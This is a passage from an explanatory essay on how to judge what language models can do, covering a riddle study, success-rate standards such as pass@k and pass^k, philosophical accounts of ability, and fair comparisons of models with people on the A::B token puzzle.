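The figures for single models are estimates that adjust for differences between the riddles. Claude Opus 4.6's unadjusted rates were 97.7% and 34.6%. Over both kinds of riddle, people averaged 65.8% and the models 67.9%, so reporting only these averages would have made the two groups look almost the same.

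About 91% of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The researchers also tested how well each model remembered the originals by giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This supports the explanation that memory produced many of both the successes and the failures.

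Memorization can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 13 of the 30 riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini did far better on the altered versions. It had apparently memorized the riddles just as well but was better at detecting when the usual answer no longer applied.

Some of the marking is debatable. One altered question asks when Christmas ends, and the only accepted answer is 25 December, although many people would say the season ends in January. But even if five of the 30 altered questions were similarly unfair, they could account for at most 17 points of the 63-point gap between Claude's unadjusted rates.

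A more serious problem is that the models and people worked under different conditions. The researchers ran every model without its extended reasoning mode and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. People had no time limit. The results are good evidence of how these models answer quickly, but they don't show how often Claude Opus 4.6 would make the same mistakes after thinking for longer.

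The altered riddles can also mislead a sensible reader. Someone who hears a famous riddle with one word changed may assume that the speaker misquoted it, and "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence, that expecting a trick is reasonable because most questions of this form contain one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether a given question does. That is a fair criticism of how the models read the questions, but it doesn't show that they can't do the reasoning the altered versions require. A control problem could ask which day comes one night after Sunday, without the cowboy. A model that passes it and fails the altered riddle can count the days but doesn't treat the riddle as a matter of counting them.

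## Deciding when a success rate justifies saying that a model can do the task

People can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it can do a task, because they mean different things by "can". Suppose a model solves 60% of fresh twelve-token A::B rows. It does about as well when a tester changes the letters and the rules, so it probably has a working method. Some people would say it can solve A::B, because it usually does. Others would say it can't, because anyone who relied on it would get a wrong row two times in five.

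### Three standards for "can"

"She can hit the bullseye" may mean that she has hit it a few times, that she usually hits it, or that she hardly ever misses. People use "can" in the same three ways for language models. A few successes show that the model is capable of producing a correct solution, success on most attempts shows that it tends to do so, and near-perfect success shows that it does so reliably.

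The right standard depends on what happens after a wrong answer. Someone who wants a model to break into a computer can keep trying until an attempt works, so a developer worried about this should take even one success in a hundred seriously. A success rate above half is enough for a user who asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. A company that sends the model's answers straight to customers needs the model to be right almost every time.

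Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, scored the same answers under several standards. They asked two OpenAI models from 2024 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, repeating every question 100 times. The table shows the share of questions each model passed, depending on how many correct answers a pass required. The figures are approximate because the researchers report them as differences from a guessing rate of 25%.

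| Correct answers needed out of 100 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 90 | 36% | 33% |
| 51 | 47% | 39% |

The standard also affects whether one prompt looks better than another. When Meincke and colleagues removed an instruction about the format of the answer, the share of questions passed under the strictest standard fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. Under the majority standard, neither model's score changed by more than chance could explain. They conclude that formatting is consistently important, but their results support this mainly for people who need the model to be right nearly every time.

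They also report that neither model did significantly better than guessing when it had to be right all 100 times. Their guesser passes 25% of the questions under every standard, which is true only of someone who picks one answer to each question and repeats it 100 times. Someone who guessed again each time would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting even 51 right on a given question, so passing 30% of the questions is far better than that kind of guessing. Comparing the models with a consistent guesser is still reasonable, because the researchers ran them at temperature zero, where a model tends to repeat itself. But a tester should specify which kind of guessing a score has to beat.

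### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures express the difference between reach and reliability. For k attempts at the same instance, pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the model solves instance x with probability p(x) and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p(x))^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x)^k\big],$$

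where the average is over the generator's instances. With one attempt, both are equal to the ordinary success rate R.

Two models can both have a success rate of 50% when Model A solves each row half the time and Model B always solves half of the rows and never solves the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| pass^10 | 0.1% | 50% |

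Model A can solve every row but isn't reliable on any. It would be useful for a puzzle like Sudoku, where a user can easily check a completed grid and ask again if it is wrong. Without a way to check, the user would have ten answers, about five of them right, and might not know which to trust.

Repeated attempts don't help Model B, but it solves half of the rows every time. The tester should find out what those rows have in common. If they are the rows that need at most five rewrites, the model meets even the strictest standard for that smaller class of tasks.

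*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly classifies tasks by the model's probability of solving them. A task is out of reach if that probability is practically zero, and feasible if it is at least some threshold δ, which excludes lucky guesses. With δ set to 0.9, all of Model A's rows fall between the two categories, while each of Model B's rows falls into one of them. But δ can be any number above zero and up to one, so the researcher still has to choose a standard.

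A tester can distinguish the two models with only two attempts at each row, because

$$\text{pass}^2 = \mathbb{E}[p(x)^2] = R^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Model A gets both attempts right on 25% of rows and Model B on 50%. With a success rate of 50%, pass^10 can be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, so calculating it also requires knowing how p(x) varies.

Raising an observed rate to the power k also tends to give too high an estimate of pass^k. If a model solves an instance on c of n attempts, a better estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

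$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, four attempts form six pairs. If two of the attempts succeeded, only one pair contains two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. Squaring the observed rate of 50% would give 25%. Five of the six pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 83%. The tester then averages these estimates over the instances.

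The difference matters for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps. If an agent handles a particular refund request correctly 90% of the time, it will get that request right ten times in a row only 35% of the time. A customer who sends the same request twice may get two different decisions.

If requests are independent random draws, the chance that an agent will get through ten different ones without a mistake is R¹⁰, not pass^k, no matter how p(x) varies. Model B has a 50% chance of solving one random row ten times in a row, but only a 0.1% chance of solving ten different random rows. A business that handles each request once needs to know R¹⁰.

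### Ability as success across possible situations

Philosophers also disagree about how much success an ability requires. Jaster's 2020 book *Agents' Abilities* defends a "success view", on which having an ability means succeeding in enough of the relevant possible situations. This helps explain why we can say both that a pianist with a broken finger can play the piano and that she can't. She would succeed in most ordinary situations, but not in those where her finger is broken.

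For A::B, the possible situations include different rows, different prompts and different random samples of the model's output. If the tester fixes the prompt and the other settings, the success rate estimates how often the model would succeed across the remaining situations. A model limited to ten output tokens is like the injured pianist, because it may be able to solve A::B in general but can't under that limit.

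One objection is that whether a model can do a task depends heavily on which situations are relevant and how many successes are enough. Meincke and colleagues compared prompts that began "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's average scores were similar, but its success rate was 61 points higher with one prompt on one question and 63 points higher with the other prompt on another question. Whether GPT-4o can answer either question may therefore depend on whether both wordings count.

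Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, discusses the related problem of how to measure how liable an ability is to fail (its fallibility). He writes that philosophers still lack an adequate account, though perhaps the most natural measure is the proportion of failures among the situations in which someone tries. The lack of one is a bigger problem for a general theory of ability than for a tester, who can list the relevant situations in the claim and let readers decide whether they are the right ones.

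The success view also needs to account for memorization. A model that had memorized the answer to every seven-token row would succeed whenever it was given one. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a huge table of memorized sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't handle new ones. A defender of the success view could make the same point by counting longer rows among the relevant situations, though the tester would need a reason to include them.

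### Success when the model attempts the task

According to an older philosophical idea, people can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Philosophers have adapted this idea to language models without assuming that a model has intentions. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task.

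A tester can check that explanation by changing the input. If the model is attempting the task, its answer should depend on the features that determine the correct answer and stay the same when only the wording changes. For example, the rows `A# #A B#` and `B# A# #A` both reduce to `B#`, so a model that applies the rules gives the same answer to both, while a program that copies its input gives two different answers.

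On this account, an answer in which the model declines to work through the Tower of Hanoi doesn't count against its ability, because it isn't an attempt. The winning model in the A::B contest also counts as able to solve twelve-token rows, even if it fails with a plain prompt, because the winning prompt provides suitable conditions. That conclusion is sensible if the claim is about following a method.

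Removing answers that aren't attempts can hide failures, just as dropping cut-off answers can. If a model attempts only 20 of 100 rows, all of them easy, and solves 19, its success rate is 95% on the rows it attempts and 19% overall. Supporters of the account recognize that a result is less reliable when a model attempts few of the questions, so a tester should report both rates.

Inability is also very hard to establish on this account, since somebody may yet find a better prompt.

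### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance is another way to allow for abilities that a test fails to bring out. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with babies. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. Poor hand control may explain the dropping.

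Raising the output limit for a model that runs out of room on A::B removes an obstacle that may have nothing to do with the knowledge being tested.

But if every obstacle counts as external to competence, almost any failure can be explained away. A model that makes a copying error in every long row might still count as perfectly competent at A::B. That kind of competence wouldn't refute VictorTaelin's claim about "long symbolic manipulations", since accurate copying over many steps is part of what he said GPTs couldn't do. Firestone acknowledges that the theoretical status of the distinction between competence and performance is still under debate.

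His examples show how to use the distinction without excusing every failure. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but this might be because their vocal tracts can't make the right sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

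Firestone applies the same reasoning to nine image-recognition networks that could learn to judge whether two shapes were touching but did little or no better than chance at judging whether they were the same. Poor visual acuity couldn't explain the failure, and people and networks had the same two possible answers. A tester who suspects that an obstacle prevents a model from solving A::B should therefore name the obstacle, remove it and test again. If the model still fails with more room, clearer token names and a way to keep its place, there is stronger evidence that it can't do the task.

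Researchers can sometimes also find competence by looking inside a model. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network developed a general method while memorized answers were still interfering with its results, and it did better once further training removed those answers. This is good evidence that a model can be competent without performing well, though large commercial models are much harder to study this way, especially for outsiders.

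### Whether one success outweighs many failures

One good success may not be enough to show that a language model can do a task if it has also failed many times. By contrast, if someone plays a difficult sonata perfectly, we usually conclude that she can play it, even if she has failed many times before.

A single failure is often weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because it may come from random variation, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer. A single success can also be weak evidence. To compare them, we need to ask how likely each would be if the model could do the task and how likely each would be if it could not.

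For example, suppose we want to know whether a model solves half of all twelve-token rows or only uses the strategy of moving left-facing tokens to the front, which works on 1.1% of them. A success is 0.5/0.011 ≈ 45 times as likely if the model solves half the rows. A failure is only 0.989/0.5 ≈ 2 times as likely if the model just uses that strategy, so one success outweighs five failures.

| Claim | Success rate if true | Success rate if false | A success favours the claim by | A failure counts against it by |
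|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has some method for twelve-token rows | 50% | 1.1% | 45 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| The model understands a yes-or-no puzzle | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| The model is highly reliable | 99% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

The asymmetry can be much stronger than in the first row. If the tester picks an instance that a model without the ability would solve only once in a million attempts, one success outweighs about 18 failures. The sonata is such a case, since nobody plays one by luck.

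With a yes-or-no puzzle, however, a failure is stronger evidence than a success, because guessing produces so many successes. A single failure counts against a claim of high reliability more than 14 successes count in its favor. Someone who wants to know whether a model can run a payroll without mistakes has more reason to care about its one failure than about a dozen successes.

The number of attempts matters too. A program that only moves the left-facing tokens to the front has a 67% chance of solving at least one of 100 random twelve-token rows. If a hundred people each try one row and only those who succeed post their results, readers may see an impressive answer from a model that does not apply the rule that equal letters vanish.

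A success is also no evidence of ability if the model could have copied the answer from the prompt or from memory, because a model without the ability would then be just as likely to succeed. A success is therefore the strongest evidence when the puzzle is new, a guess is very unlikely to be right, and the prompt gives at most a method for solving it.

These calculations treat the results as independent. If a model fails 25 rows because a scoring program can't read its answers, the failures share one cause and are hardly stronger evidence of inability than a single failure. Similarly, a model that solves the same familiar row 25 times may be repeating one memorized answer.

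### Comparing models with people

When a model fails a task, people often say that even a child could do better. Defending the contest, VictorTaelin wrote that he was confident that "the average human kid can absolutely learn" to solve A::B without help. He argued that most twelve-token rows need only about six swaps and are therefore far simpler than long division.

He may be right, but he didn't test any children, and the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for people. Before each swap, a child has to find two tokens that face each other and remember which rule applies. In *The Riddle Riddle*, the study with the cowboy and his horse, people solved only about half of the real riddles, which also shows why it is worth testing them. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence, a bias called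 "anthropofabulation".

For twenty-token rows, VictorTaelin relied on his comparison with human calculators, who did arithmetic as a job. He doesn't say whether their success rate of over 99% is for first answers or for results after checking.

Someone who makes one unnoticed mistake in every 200 rewrites would solve 94% of twenty-token rows that need 13 rewrites, which is about average for that length, but only 61% of the hardest ones, which need 100. People would need to be more accurate than this, or catch most of their mistakes, to reach the near-100% rate he expected.

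A fair comparison would give both groups the same fresh rows and the same scoring rule. It would also have to match the other conditions as closely as possible:

| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The four rules and a worked example | The same rules and example in the prompt |
| Practice | A few solved rows to study, or none | The same solved rows in the prompt, or none |
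| Working space | Paper, or mental work only | Room to write out steps, or an immediate answer |
| Time | Enough to finish the longest row | An output limit that allows the longest solution |
| Checking | Permission to review and correct the work | An instruction to review and correct the work |

The time limit could easily determine the result. If a person copies the whole row after every rewrite and writes one token per second, an average twenty-token row takes under five minutes, but the longest takes 34 minutes. A ten-minute limit would make people fail some rows for the same reason that a low output limit makes models fail.

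Firestone recommends putting the limits machines face on people, and the limits people face on machines, to see whether the differences between them remain. In one experiment, people saw patterns of visual noise that an image-recognition network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from labels available to the network, they agreed with it more often than chance. Some of the network's strange answers may therefore have come from having to pick a label.

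Testing people and models under identical conditions can still favour one of them. In a dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe, language models did well on analogies between strings of letters, but worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. One side concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which people could do by looking back at it but which was difficult for the models without a program.

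For A::B, a tester should therefore sometimes try giving people and models different forms of help. People might benefit from crossing out tokens with a pencil, while a model might do better with a number beside each token. The test would then compare what each can do with suitable tools, so any claim based on it would have to mention the tools.

Practice is the hardest condition to match between children and models. A model may have trained on puzzles like A::B, while a child has years of experience with games and school arithmetic. VictorTaelin claimed that children could learn A::B by themselves, so the relevant test would give children and models only the rules and a worked example. If children then succeeded and a model needed a contestant's detailed prompt, that would be good evidence that children were better at working out a method, even though a GPT could carry one out.
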